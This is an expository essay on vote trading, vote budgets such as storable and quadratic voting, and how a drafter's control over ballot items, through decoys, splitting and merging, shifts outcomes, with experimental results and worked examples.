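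Separate votes stop deals much more effectively in a referendum than in a legislature. Buchanan and Tullock observed that voters can't check each other's secret ballots, don't know when another suitable issue will come up, and have too little influence for a trade to be worth the effort. Splitting a referendum package therefore blocks harmful deals but also helpful ones that voters have no other way to make. Voters also depend on a drafter to write the compromise, whereas legislators can negotiate their own.

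### Trading favours in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments suggest that people trade votes even when they can't negotiate or make binding promises. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020), 225 participants in committees of three voted on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal needed two votes to pass and, if passed, gave a different member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. Participants could not communicate, and they played 12 rounds in changing groups so they couldn't build a reputation.

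Selfish members should reject every proposal, by the same backward reasoning that applies to a series of bills. Nobody will repay a favour on the last proposal, so nobody has a reason to offer one earlier.

In some sessions a chair chose the order of the proposals, and in others a computer chose it at random. Some committees saw how each member had voted, while others saw only the result. The first three rows of the table show how often members voted for a proposal that would lose them points.

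| | Random order, secret votes | Chair's order, secret votes | Random order, open votes | Chair's order, open votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 35% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Second proposal | 22% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
| Third proposal | 10% | 20% | 15% | 28% |
| Average number passed | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.75 | 2.16 |

Members often supported early proposals in the hope that someone would return the favour. This was more common in open votes, but it also happened in secret ones. The order of separate votes makes no difference when everyone votes sincerely, but here it gave an advantage to the chair, who could put their own proposal first. Chairs did so in 61 per cent of cases, and more often as they gained experience.

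The member whose proposal came last sometimes punished the chair for going first, but not enough to deter chairs from doing so. When votes were secret, that member supported the first proposal only 19 per cent of the time if it was the chair's, compared with 48 per cent if it was someone else's. Chairs were more willing than other members to return favours when votes were secret. Committees with a chair passed more proposals, but the increase was statistically significant only when the chair's own proposal came second.

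Fischbacher and Schudy point out that these trades were efficient by design, since every proposal that passed added 2 points to the group's total. If each proposal had given its supporter only 3 points, passing it would have lowered the total by 1. Members could still have gained by giving up 2 points to get 3, though they would have needed more confidence that the other person would repay them. Greater trust would then have lowered the group's total by helping more of these proposals pass.

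In the earlier experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, some committees first considered a package of all three proposals, which would give each member 2 points. Any member could veto the package. After a veto, the committee voted on the proposals separately, in an order everyone already knew. Selfish members should accept the package because they would expect the separate votes to pass nothing.

The package failed in 64 per cent of cases when the later votes were open and 48 per cent when they were secret. With open votes, members whose proposal came first on the list vetoed the package 47 per cent of the time. They could expect about 1.5 points more from separate votes than from the package, while members whose proposal came last could expect about 3.7 points less. As the first-listed members learned to exploit their advantage, their veto rate rose from about 20 per cent in early rounds to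 about 70 per cent in late ones.

These vetoes show that a package that benefits everyone can fail because someone wants to pass their own bill without paying for anyone else's. Ruling out separate votes after a veto would remove that temptation, but it would also let the drafter make the kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer that helped Oregon's school officials win larger budgets.

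## Vote budgets: how the list of items shifts power

A vote budget gives each voter a fixed number of votes or credits to distribute among the items on a ballot. Voters can give way on one item and press harder on another without finding a trading partner or waiting for someone to write a package. In the deadlock between two parties with one bill each, members could put their whole budget on their own party's bill, and both bills would pass. But votes put on one item are no longer available for the others, so a drafter who adds, merges or divides items can change how much influence people have over the rest of the ballot.

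### Four schemes

*Cumulative voting* is normally used to elect several people at once. Voters spread a fixed number of votes over the candidates and may put them all on one, which helps minorities win seats. Some American companies elect their boards this way, and Illinois used it for the lower house of its legislature until 1980. If it were applied to issues, each voter might get 36 votes to cast for or against any items on the ballot, and an item would pass if it got more votes for than against.

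The economist Alessandra Casella designed *storable votes* for committees that decide a series of proposals one at a time. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003) tested a version in which each member has one regular vote on every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to add wherever they like. Members find out how much a proposal matters to them only when it comes up, so they must weigh it against proposals they haven't seen yet.

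*Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2004) proposes a system of the same name that removes that uncertainty. Voters see a closed list of issues, know their opinions on all of them, and distribute all their votes at the same time.

In *quadratic voting*, each extra vote on an item costs more than the last. Casting x votes on an item costs x², so 4 votes for one item, 3 against another and 1 for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl's original version uses real money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to divide among several referendums, so that rich voters have no advantage. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) states the same rule in reverse, with the number of votes equal to the square root of the credits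 spent, so a voter who puts 36 credits on one item casts 6 votes.

### How spending reveals stakes

Suppose a voter thinks that one more vote is equally likely to change the result on any item. Under a linear budget, where every vote uses the same share of the budget, each vote does the most good on the item where the voter has the most at stake, so the voter puts every vote on that item. The votes then show which item matters most to the voter, but not how much more it matters than the others.

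Under a quadratic budget, the voter spreads the credits across items. Let s(j) be the voter's stake in item j, and p(j) the chance that one more vote changes the result on that item. The voter chooses the number of votes x(j) on each item to maximize the sum of p(j) × s(j) × x(j), while keeping the sum of x(j)² within the budget. The best choice makes x(j) proportional to p(j) × s(j), so if p is the same for every item, votes are proportional to stakes. A voter with stakes of 4 and 3 and a budget of 25 credits then casts 4 votes on the first item and 3 on the second.

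In practice p differs between items. A post on the forum LessWrong, *voting like mechanisms which address size of preferences*, objects that voters will therefore hold back on items they expect to lose, however much they care about them. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) gives equations for the best way to spread a quadratic budget, but a voter needs to know how everyone else has spread their budgets to solve them.

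A fixed budget also can't show that one voter cares more than another about the whole ballot. Someone who feels strongly about every item gets the same 36 credits as someone who hardly cares about any. Hortala-Vallve proves that, without payments, every rule that works regardless of what voters know about each other has this limit. Such a rule can depend only on how strongly each voter feels about one item relative to the others, because voters would exaggerate how much they care overall.

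Within that limit, budgets can work well. Hortala-Vallve shows that with two voters, two issues and stakes drawn independently from a uniform distribution, qualitative voting does as well as any workable rule can. If the voters disagree on both issues and care more about different ones, each wins the one they care about more. The result extends to three voters if their stakes in the two issues differ enough. But the more voters know about each other's preferences, the more strategically they vote, and there may be no stable way for them to divide their votes. Hortala-Vallve also proves that no rule can respond to strength of preference, always follow a unanimous opinion, and make honest voting each voter's best choice whatever others do.

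### Storable votes in the laboratory

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's main sessions involved 182 students at two Californian universities. In groups of two, three or six, they voted on two or three proposals in a row, with as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer gave each student a random stake between −100 and 100 in each proposal. Students earned the size of that stake if the vote went their way.

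The table shows predicted earnings as a percentage of what the group would earn if the side with the larger total stake always won. The prediction for groups of three is a range because several equilibria are possible.

| Group size | One vote per proposal | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 96.3–97.3% | 96.4% |
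| 6 | 95.1% | 96.6% | 96.5% |

Actual earnings were very close to these predictions. Storable votes beat ordinary voting in every session with groups of two or six, but in only one of the four sessions with groups of three. Ordinary voting does badly in small, even-sized groups because a coin toss settles every tie. Bonus votes often let the side that cares more win instead. Three voters can't tie under ordinary voting, so there is less to gain from storable votes.

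The students did not follow the best strategy exactly. In a group of two with two proposals, a member should cast one vote on the first proposal if their stake is below 50 and all three if it is above, but many students cast two when their stake was in the middle. Casella and colleagues show why this did little harm. In a group of two, any strategy that always puts more votes on higher stakes improves on ordinary voting, so people can benefit from storable votes without solving a difficult strategic problem. But nobody in these experiments could add, merge or divide proposals, and each student's stakes were independent of everyone else's. The experiments therefore don't show how well budgets work when a self-interested drafter writes the list.

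### Dividing a concern into several items

Suppose a voter cares about only one item and has 36 credits. Under a linear budget, the voter can put 36 votes on that item. If the drafter splits it into four items and the voter divides the credits evenly, each gets 9 votes. Under a quadratic budget, the same 36 credits give 6 votes on the single item, or 3 votes on each of the four if it is split.

| | One item | Each of four items | Each of k items |
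|---|---|---|---|
| Linear budget of 36 | 36 votes | 9 votes | 36/k votes |
| Quadratic budget of 36 | 6 votes | 3 votes | 6/√k votes |

Splitting a concern into k items therefore divides a supporter's votes on each item by k under a linear budget and by √k under a quadratic one. To keep 6 votes on each of the four items under the quadratic budget, a voter would need 144 credits.

Splitting a concern affects opponents as well as supporters, so the smaller factor doesn't mean that quadratic voting protects supporters better. If both sides have a fixed budget for the concern and spread it evenly over the parts, their votes on each part fall by the same factor and the same side wins. Splitting changes the result when a longer list affects the two sides differently.

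This can happen with storable votes, because everyone has a regular vote on each proposal but the number of bonus votes may not increase with the number of proposals. Suppose three committee members strongly support a proposal that five others mildly oppose, and everyone has one bonus vote, worth as much as a regular vote. If the five save their bonus votes for something else, the three win by 6 to 5. If the chair divides the proposal into four parts, everyone has a regular vote on each part but still only one bonus vote. The three can win one part by 6 to 5 if they all use their bonus votes on it, but they lose the other three parts by 3 to 5.

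Splitting can also draw votes away from a concern. Suppose a library is worth 8 to a voter and a bus route is worth 4. With a linear budget and two items, the voter puts every vote on the library. If the drafter divides the library into four parts worth 2 each, the bus route becomes the most valuable item, and the voter puts every vote there instead. The switch is reasonable because a vote can now help win only a quarter of the library, which is worth less to the voter than the bus route.

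A quadratic budget reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The voter spends credits in proportion to the square of each stake, so the library and the bus route share the 36 credits in the ratio 64 to 16, and the library gets 28.8. After the library is split into four parts with a stake of 2 each, the parts together have the same weight as the bus route (4 × 2² = 4²), and the voter spends only 18 credits on them. The split changes Hortala-Vallve's relative stakes even though the voter's opinions stay the same, because those stakes depend on what the drafter counts as one item.

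### Merging one side's projects and splitting the other's

A drafter could try to use this against a particular group. A commenter on *voting like mechanisms which address size of preferences* warns that quadratic voting, or any other scheme in which voters direct their votes, is easy to game by listing many small items that one group wants and a few large bundles that another group wants. The commenter calls this "soaking off", a wargaming term for letting opponents waste their strength on less important fights. The commenter gives no worked example, and which group gains depends on how both sides vote.

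Suppose two groups of equal size, East and West, each want four projects. Every project is worth 3 to each member of the group that wants it and is a loss of 2 to each member of the other group. Everyone has 36 votes and uses 20 to support their own side's projects and 16 to oppose the other side's. Each group spreads its support evenly but chooses which of the other side's items to oppose. An item fails if its vote is tied.

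If a group's four projects are separate items, each member puts 5 votes on each one. The other group can defeat three of them by putting 5 votes against each, which takes 15 of its 16 votes. If the projects are combined into one item, it passes by 20 to 16. The table shows the results on three ballots.

| Ballot | West's projects passed | East's projects passed | Gain per member of West | Gain per member of East |
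|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight separate | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Each side's four merged | 4 | 4 | +4 | +4 |
| West's merged, East's separate | 4 | 1 | +10 | −5 |

A drafter who favours West would choose the last ballot. The results are the same if the 36 units are quadratic credits. Taking square roots doesn't change the winner when the two groups are equal in size and everyone within a group spends the same way, because the side with more credits on an item also has more votes on it.

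East can reply by spreading its support unevenly. If West puts 5 votes against each of three projects, East can pass all four by putting 6 votes on each of those three and its other 2 on the fourth. If West knew about the change, it could again defeat three of the four, so East has to keep its plan secret.

East can also move 4 votes from its own projects to cast 20 against the bundle, which defeats it on a tie. East then has 4 votes for each of its own projects, and West's 5 votes still defeat three of them. The only item that passes is one of East's projects, which leaves East's members 3 better off and West's members 2 worse off. Merging has now hurt West because all four of its projects depended on the same close vote.

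West could respond by putting more votes on the bundle, and East could respond to that. No pair of fixed plans is stable, since at least one side would always change its plan if it knew the other's. Hortala-Vallve compares qualitative voting to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Players in such games do best to be unpredictable.

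Merging items helps a group that can outvote its opponents on the merged item. A drafter who merges a weaker group's projects to help it may harm it instead, because separate items let the group concentrate its votes on a project its opponents have neglected. If West has 100 members and East has 150, and each member uses 20 votes for their own side and 16 against the other, a bundle of West's four projects loses by 2,000 votes to 2,400. If the projects are separate, East might put 600 votes against each, and West could give up three and pass the fourth with all 2,000 of its votes. With quadratic credits, the bundle loses by about 447 votes to 600, while the single project passes by about 447 to 300.

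The drafter's advantage also disappears in this example if everyone has quadratic credits and casts votes in proportion to their stakes. If the groups are equal in size, each member of West casts about 5.7 votes for the bundle and each member of East casts 4.8 against it. On each of East's projects, supporters cast 1.8 votes each and opponents cast about 0.9. All eight projects pass, as they would on the other two ballots. Under a linear budget, if voters put everything on the item with the highest stake, they would all spend their 36 votes on the bundle, which is worth 12 to West and −8 to East. The bundle would fail on a tie, and East's projects would fail because nobody would have any votes left for them.

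### Decoy items

The LessWrong post describes another way to exploit a vote budget. A party can propose an item that has no realistic chance of passing but that its opponents still have to vote down. If they use votes to defeat it, they have fewer left for the items the first party cares about most.

Suppose East and West are again equal in size, with 36 votes per member. West wants a stadium that would benefit each of its members by 10 and harm each member of East by 10. If the stadium is the only item, both sides cast all their votes on it and it fails on a tie. The drafter then adds a proposal to close a clinic in East. Closing it would harm each member of East by 20 and save each member of West 1 in tax.

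If both sides use all their votes, West can't outvote East on both items, but if it has fewer votes on one, it must have more on the other. So exactly one of the two proposals passes unless East guesses exactly how West will divide its votes. West was certain to lose before the decoy was added, but now it will probably win on one of the two items.

East's fear of losing the clinic makes the stadium easier for West to pass. If East divides a linear budget in proportion to its stakes, it casts 24 votes against closing the clinic and 12 against the stadium, so West can pass the stadium with 13 votes. Quadratic credits make the decoy more effective here. To cast twice as many votes on the clinic as on the stadium, East must spend four times as many credits, which means 28.8 on the clinic and 7.2 on the stadium. West can then pass the stadium with 8 credits.

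Decoys are most damaging when the items come up one after another. The post suggests that a party could introduce the same threatening bill repeatedly until its opponents run out of votes. If East spends 9 votes each time to defend the clinic, it has none left after four attempts, while West may not have spent any.

A decoy works only if opponents believe it might pass. If West's members used the clinic too, East could safely ignore the proposal to close it. A third group that wanted to keep the clinic might also defeat the closure without East's help. The drafter also takes a risk, because a decoy that opponents ignore may pass even if the drafter's own side doesn't want it. Storable votes offer some protection because everyone has a regular vote on each proposal. A majority that opposes a decoy can defeat it without bonus votes, unless the other side uses bonus votes to pass it.

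The post and the comment are informal arguments, with no model of how voters would respond and no evidence from real votes. The examples with East and West show that both tactics can work, but not how often they would. People have suggested several fixes, including refunding votes spent on the losing side.

### What formal studies say about control of the list

Research suggests that the order of votes matters very little, although the post concludes that who decides which bills come to a vote, and in what order, is critical. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) asked whether a chair could get other members to use up their bonus votes before the chair's favourite proposal came up. Each member had a regular vote on every proposal and one bonus vote. The list of proposals was fixed, and the chair announced the order in advance.

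In this model, the order matters only because it can reveal the chair's priorities. Suppose there are three members, two proposals and stakes drawn from a uniform distribution. In one equilibrium, the chair always puts their favourite proposal first and uses the bonus vote on it. The other members, who know this, use their bonus votes on that proposal only if they care about it at least one and a half times as much as the second. The chance that each of them votes this way falls from a half to a third, so the chair faces less competition. In another equilibrium, the chair orders the proposals at random and gains nothing.

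The effects were tiny in every case Casella calculated. In the committees of three and four for which the paper plots results, control of the order changed the group's expected gain by about 0.2 per cent at most. The effects were also small in a laboratory experiment with 112 students. Most students used their bonus vote on the proposal that mattered most to them, whoever set the order, and the average difference in earnings between chairs and other members was always below 1 per cent.

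Casella left control over the content of the agenda to future work, but suggested that the same conclusions might carry over, because members are often unsure what will come up later even when nobody is manipulating the list. This is plausible if the chair only picks from existing proposals, but less convincing if the chair can write new ones, since the chair can then create threats that others must spend votes to defeat. The model also treats members' opinions as independent of each other, so it has no groups like East and West for a drafter to target.

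John Patty and Elizabeth Penn studied the choice of proposals in *Uncertainty, polarization, and proposal incentives under quadratic voting* (2017). They considered the version of quadratic voting that uses real money, in which each voter's payment goes to the other voters. With three voters, the proposer receives half of what each of the other two spends on the proposal. Those two will spend nothing if the result is obvious in advance, so the proposer has a reason to choose something on which their opinions are hard to predict. In elections, quadratic voting similarly encourages candidates with polarised platforms.

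This resembles the decoy argument, because in both cases a proposer benefits from making other people spend. But Patty and Penn's proposer profits directly from the payments. When voters have a fixed budget of credits and nobody collects the credits they spend, a drafter gains only if opponents run short of credits for other items.

Georgescu and colleagues note that no one had yet rigorously analyzed the fixed-budget version. Their own model gives everyone the same number of credits, but its "issues" are rival options in a single election, of which only one can win. They prove that adding a near-copy of an existing option doesn't change the winner, provided the copy itself doesn't win. This doesn't rule out manipulation by splitting, because they assume that people keep the same votes on the existing options when the copy appears. With a fixed budget, people may have to change those votes.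 Supporters who each cast 6 votes for an option, using 36 credits, could divide those credits between it and its copy, giving each about 4.2 votes. A rival with the same number of supporters and 5 votes from each would then win.

A more direct analysis of splitting and merging comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. In *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes*, Skowron, Szufa and colleagues (2020) study ballots on which each voter can divide one vote among the projects in any proportions. The simplest counting rule funds projects in order of total support until the money runs out. Suppose the budget is 2 and projects A and B cost 2 each. If A gets 0.6 of the vote and B gets 0.4, A wins. If the drafter splits A into two projects that cost 1 each, they get 0.3 each, and B wins instead.

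Ranking projects by support per unit of cost solves this problem, because each half of the first project has the same ratio as the whole. But under this rule, merging projects that would have won can make them lose. Suppose the budget is 10 and the projects are as follows.

| Project | Cost | Support | Support per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| B | 10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
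| A and C merged | 10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

With three separate projects, the rule funds A first. B no longer fits, so C gets the rest of the money. If A and C form one project, the rule funds B first, which uses the whole budget. Skowron and colleagues compare six counting rules in detail, and each is vulnerable to splitting, merging or both. These results concern projects competing for the same money, whereas yes-or-no items can all pass together. The results also assume that voters give the parts of a split project exactly as much support in total as they gave the whole, so they do not cover voters who move support to other projects after a split.

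*Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) comes close to testing a drafter's control over the list. In its model, rival proposers choose which of their projects to put on the ballot. But voters can approve as many projects as they like, so a new project doesn't use up votes that others need.

In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) study a vote budget in a programme that rewards blockchain projects for completed work. They simulated 133 voters and 374 projects. In one kind of attack, several projects joined forces and asked their supporters to split their votes among them. Under quadratic voting, this barely changed how the money was shared. The simulations kept the list of projects fixed, so they did not test what would happen if a project divided itself into several.

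Yu and colleagues also show that quadratic voting rewards a form of vote trading. Two people who want different projects and have 36 credits each can each cast 6 votes for their own project. If each instead gives half of their credits to the other's project, each project gets 2 × √18, or about 8.5 votes.

By the same arithmetic, a project could gain from being split. Yu and colleagues' quadratic rule divides the money in proportion to votes. If two projects each have one supporter with 36 credits, each project gets 6 votes and half the money. If the first project is split into four parts and its supporter puts 9 credits on each, each part gets 3 votes. The four parts then have 12 votes in total and receive two-thirds of the money. On a ballot of yes-or-no items, votes for different parts can't be added together, so each part would have half the votes the whole project had.

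## Whether separate elections protect or defeat vote budgets

A decoy works because East can't use the same votes to defend its clinic and oppose West's stadium. One way to prevent this is to hold an independent election on each issue, with a separate budget that voters can't move or save. East's members would then have 36 votes to use on the clinic and another 36 to use on the stadium, and both proposals would fail on a tie. But voters would no longer have a reason to ration their votes.

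### Why separate budgets lead back to majority rule

A voter who slightly prefers that an item pass will cast every available vote for it, because an extra vote can only make that more likely and unused votes have no other use. A voter who cares a hundred times as much does the same. Everyone with an opinion on an item therefore casts the same number of votes, whether the budget is linear or quadratic, and the item passes exactly when its supporters outnumber its opponents.

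Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each, while 11,000 others would each lose $2. If everyone has 6 votes to use only on the park, it fails by 66,000 votes to 60,000, and the town misses a net gain of $978,000. *An experimental study of storeable votes* (2006), the published version of Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's experiment, describes ordinary majority rule as voting with "non-storable votes".

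Some people with weak opinions might stay home or hold back out of consideration for others, but they could do that under ordinary majority rule too.

### Votes that cost money

Separate elections can still measure how much each issue matters to voters under Posner and Weyl's version of quadratic voting, in which people pay for votes with money and the organisers share the proceeds among the voters.

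Let s be a voter's stake in dollars and p the chance that one more vote changes the result. Buying x votes has an expected gain of psx dollars and costs x² dollars, so the voter does best by buying ps/2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, each supporter of the park buys 50 times as many votes as each opponent, and the park passes by about 45 to 1.

Voters here limit how many votes they buy because they can spend the money on other things. Adding the clinic as a decoy does little harm, since the best number of votes for East's members to buy on the stadium doesn't depend on the clinic unless they run out of money. If an item is split into four equal parts, each side buys a quarter as many votes on each part, so the same side wins.

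The obvious objection is that a dollar matters less to the rich. Suppose 100 wealthy residents want a road that 900 poorer ones oppose, and everyone feels equally strongly, but a dollar matters a tenth as much to the wealthy. Each wealthy resident then buys ten times as many votes as each poorer one and pays 100 times as much. Counting each poorer resident's votes as one, the road passes by 1,000 to 900. If the town returns the money in equal shares, each poorer resident gets back almost 11 times what they spent. That refund may still be far too small to make up for the road, because people don't pay much for votes that are unlikely to change the result.

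Posner and Weyl argue that their scheme would nevertheless produce fairer results than the present system. Giving every voter the same number of credits would remove the advantage of wealth. But credits have no value outside the ballot, so voters save them only if they can use them on another item.

### How linking decisions reveals stakes

In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that linking enough decisions can reveal how much each person has at stake without using money. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) restate the result in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*. A group faces many copies of the same kind of decision, and everyone knows how often each size of stake tends to occur. Members report their stakes in every decision, but they must report each size in its expected proportion. The group then decides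 each issue as if the reports were true.

Suppose two voters disagree on every issue, and each is equally likely to have a stake of 5 or 1 in any of them. Ideally, the voter with the larger stake would win, and a coin toss would decide if the stakes were equal. On a single issue, both voters would claim a stake of 5, so a coin toss would settle it. If they decide 100 issues together, each must claim a stake of 5 on exactly 50 of them.

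Claiming 5 instead of 1 raises a voter's chance of winning an issue from 25 to 75 per cent. That is worth 2.5 if the true stake is 5 but only 0.5 if it is 1, so voters use their high claims where they care most. A few claims are still false. With 100 issues, for example, someone with a stake of 5 in 53 of them has to understate three, and about 4 per cent of all claims are false on average. This share falls towards zero as the number of issues grows.

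The table shows each voter's average gain per issue, where winning is worth the voter's stake and losing is worth nothing.

| Issues linked together | Average gain per issue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 1.96 |
| Honest reports | 2.00 |

Setting a separate quota for each issue loses the whole gain from linking, because both voters then have to make the same claim however they feel, just as voters with separate budgets all cast the same number of votes. But linking only two issues achieves half of the possible gain, and linking ten achieves three-quarters.

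With three or more sizes of stake, voters may lie more often than the quota requires, because two small lies can hurt a voter less than one large one. Ball and colleagues found that the original paper did not account for this, and showed that the theorem still holds with a looser limit on the number of lies.

The theorem's other assumptions matter more when someone controls the list of issues. The theorem requires stakes to be independent across issues and voters, to come from a known distribution, and to add up across issues. A drafter could replace 20 issues that one voter hardly cares about with serious threats to that voter. The voter might then have a stake of 5 in 70 issues but could still claim it on only 50.

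Linking issues may also fail when nobody knows how their stakes are related. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies someone who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Linking the decisions brings no benefit if the relationship between them is entirely unknown.

Vote budgets use the same idea but do not require a quota for each size of stake. Casella's (2005) conditions for storable votes to improve on majority rule include preferences that are not too polarised and a long enough series of decisions. Preferences in the East and West examples are too polarised.

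### A budget for each policy area

A compromise is to give voters a separate budget for each policy area, such as health or transport. In the two-voter example, dividing 100 issues into ten areas of ten lowers the average gain only from 1.96 to 1.88. Separate budgets would also prevent a threat to East's clinic from drawing votes away from the stadium.

The loss could be much greater in practice, because people often care more about one whole area than another. Someone who cares only about health could no longer use their transport votes on it. An area with only one item would go back to majority rule.

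Decoys would still work within an area. If West can't use the clinic to draw votes away from the stadium, it can threaten to close East's swimming pool. Whoever defines the areas would also gain some power and face the same problem as judges who decide how broad a "subject" is.

### Refunding votes on the losing side

Arturo Macías designed a version of storable votes in which everyone starts with the same number of votes. After each decision, the winners give up the votes they cast, which are divided equally among everyone. The losers keep theirs, so voters have less reason to hold back on an item they expect to lose. A minority that keeps losing also builds up votes for later.

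Macías tested the scheme by simulation in *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism*. He scored the results on a scale where 0 means victories go to the two sides at random and 1 is the best possible outcome for the group. The scheme scored between 0.7 and 1 when the minority made up more than 10 per cent of voters. With smaller minorities, the scores were unstable and often low. In a later forum post, Macías says that simulations alone are incomplete evidence and proposes adding experiments on people.

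Refunds can reduce the number of votes a side uses up on a decoy. Suppose the town votes on closing East's clinic before it votes on the stadium. East and West are the same size, and each member casts 24 votes on the clinic, so the closure fails on a tie. Because East won, its members lose the votes they cast, while West's members get theirs back.

| Votes per member | East | West |
|---|---|---|
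| Before the clinic vote | 36 | 36 |
| After East pays | 12 | 36 |
| After everyone gets an equal share of East's votes | 24 | 48 |

West can now pass the stadium with 25 votes per member. Without refunds, each side would have had 12 votes left, and the stadium would have failed on a tie. The refund lets West make a serious threat without losing any votes if the threat fails.

The town could deduct from the winners' budgets only as many votes as they needed to win. Defeating a decoy that nobody supported would then use up no votes, but East would still use up the full 24 here because West cast 24.

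West's advantage is temporary. After spending votes to win the stadium, West has 35.5 votes left per member and East has 36.5. But the stadium is already approved, and whoever schedules the votes can put another decoy before the next item that matters to West.

### Neutral drafters and open lists

A drafter with no stake in the results would have no reason to add decoys. But they would still have to decide whether the library is one item or four, and that choice affects how people spread their votes. Interest groups would also have a reason to lobby the drafter.

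An open right to propose items would let East respond to a decoy with one of its own. This might deter West, or it might leave both sides spending most of their votes on defence. A right to divide items would let voters separate an unpopular project from a popular one. Opponents could also use it to break up an item whose supporters have few votes to spare.

Participatory budgeting offers some evidence on open lists, because residents often propose the projects. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* gives an example with a €75,000 budget and two groups, TREE and BIKE. The city funds projects in order of popularity and skips any that cost more than the money left.

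| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| TREE 1 | €50,000 | 6,000 |
| TREE 2 | €30,000 | 5,000 |
| BIKE 1 | €10,000 | 4,000 |
| TREE 3 | €30,000 | 3,000 |
| BIKE 2 | €7,000 | 2,000 |
| BIKE 3 | €7,000 | 1,000 |

If both groups submit everything, TREE gets €50,000 and BIKE gets €24,000. TREE can raise its share to €60,000 by withholding its most popular project, which makes room for its other two. This leaves BIKE with €10,000, but BIKE can get €14,000 by withholding its own most popular project. Neither group can then gain by changing its submissions, and voters cannot vote for the most popular project overall.

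Such tactics were worthwhile less often in data from real elections. The study took 187 past elections with up to ten projects and randomly assigned the projects to imaginary proposers. Under the popularity rule, there were 133 elections out of 187 with two proposers, and 130 out of 140 with five, in which no proposer could gain by withholding a project. In the other cases, strategic withholding meant that about a sixth fewer voters, on average, got at least one project they liked.

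This suggests that competition limits the value of withholding projects. It is weaker evidence about decoys, because these voters had no vote budget to exhaust. The study also treats the projects as fixed, whereas real proposers can redesign them. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) models proposers who choose how much funding to request, and notes that those with similar projects might merge them.

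### Giving groups a share of the decisions

A group can instead change how it counts votes so that a minority wins some of the decisions. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) give the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about both dinner and a film and can each choose one.

Conitzer and colleagues want each of n people to get at least 1/n of what they would get by deciding everything alone. This is impossible when two people disagree and there is only one issue to decide, so the researchers let a person fall short if changing one decision would give them their share. Choosing the decisions that maximise the product of everyone's gains always meets this relaxed standard, but those decisions can be very hard to find.

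The guarantee protects individuals in small groups that decide many issues. But if 1,000 people decide ten issues, every possible result meets the standard, because each person's most important issue is always worth more than a thousandth of their total.

In *Proportional Public Decisions*, Skowron and Górecki (2022) seek to protect groups instead. If 51 per cent of voters disagree with the other 49 per cent on everything, majority rule gives the larger group every decision. Skowron and Górecki want the two groups to win roughly 51 and 49 per cent of the decisions.

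One way to do this is the *Method of Equal Shares*. With n voters and m issues, each voter gets m imaginary dollars, and each decision costs n dollars, split among the voters who want it. At each step, the group makes whichever decision costs its supporters the least per person, until no group of supporters can afford another. Majority voting can settle any remaining issues.

Suppose West has six voters, East has four, and the two groups disagree on all five issues. Each voter gets $5, and a decision costs $10. West's voters have $30 and win three issues, while East's have $20 and win two. But the ballots don't show how much each issue matters to a voter, so East may win the two issues it cares about least.

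A drafter who favours West can exploit this by adding five proposals to close services in East. If West's voters support all the closures, there are ten disputed issues, of which West wins six and East four. The result is still proportional, but East is worse off. Suppose East's voters gain 1 from each original issue they win and lose 1 from each closure. Before the closures were added, East gained 2. Afterwards it has a net loss of 1 whichever four issues it wins, because each original issue it wins leaves it one fewer win to block a closure. If the tie-breaking rule takes the original issues first, West wins all five of them.

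The decoys fail if West's voters admit they don't want the closures. All ten voters then pay $1 each to reject each closure, which uses up exactly the extra money the five new issues gave them. But voters have other reasons to misreport their opinions. Someone who supports a decision that is sure to pass can save money by voting against it and letting the others pay. According to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), no budgeting rule can both meet even a weak standard of proportionality and always make honest voting the best choice.

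Skowron and Górecki's formal guarantees are weaker than an exact share because they also cover groups whose members disagree. With 100 issues, Equal Shares guarantees that the members of any group of 40 per cent of voters agree with more than 12 decisions on average. Proportional Approval Voting guarantees more than 19. This rule counts the first decision a voter agrees with as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the decisions with the highest total. Both results assume that any combination of decisions is possible. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) extends such rules to issues that constrain each other, but its full guarantees hold only for restricted lists of issues.

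### Splitting and merging projects in a shared budget

*A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (Faliszewski and Talmon, 2018) proposes two tests for rules that choose public projects. If someone splits a winning project into parts that have the same supporters and add up to the same cost, at least one part should win. If someone merges several winning projects that have the same supporters, the merged project should win.

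The result often depends on whether a rule counts projects or money. The next example, adapted from Faliszewski and Talmon with slightly different costs, has three voters and a budget of 40.

| Projects | Cost of each | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 |
| D and E | 19 | Voters 1 and 2 |

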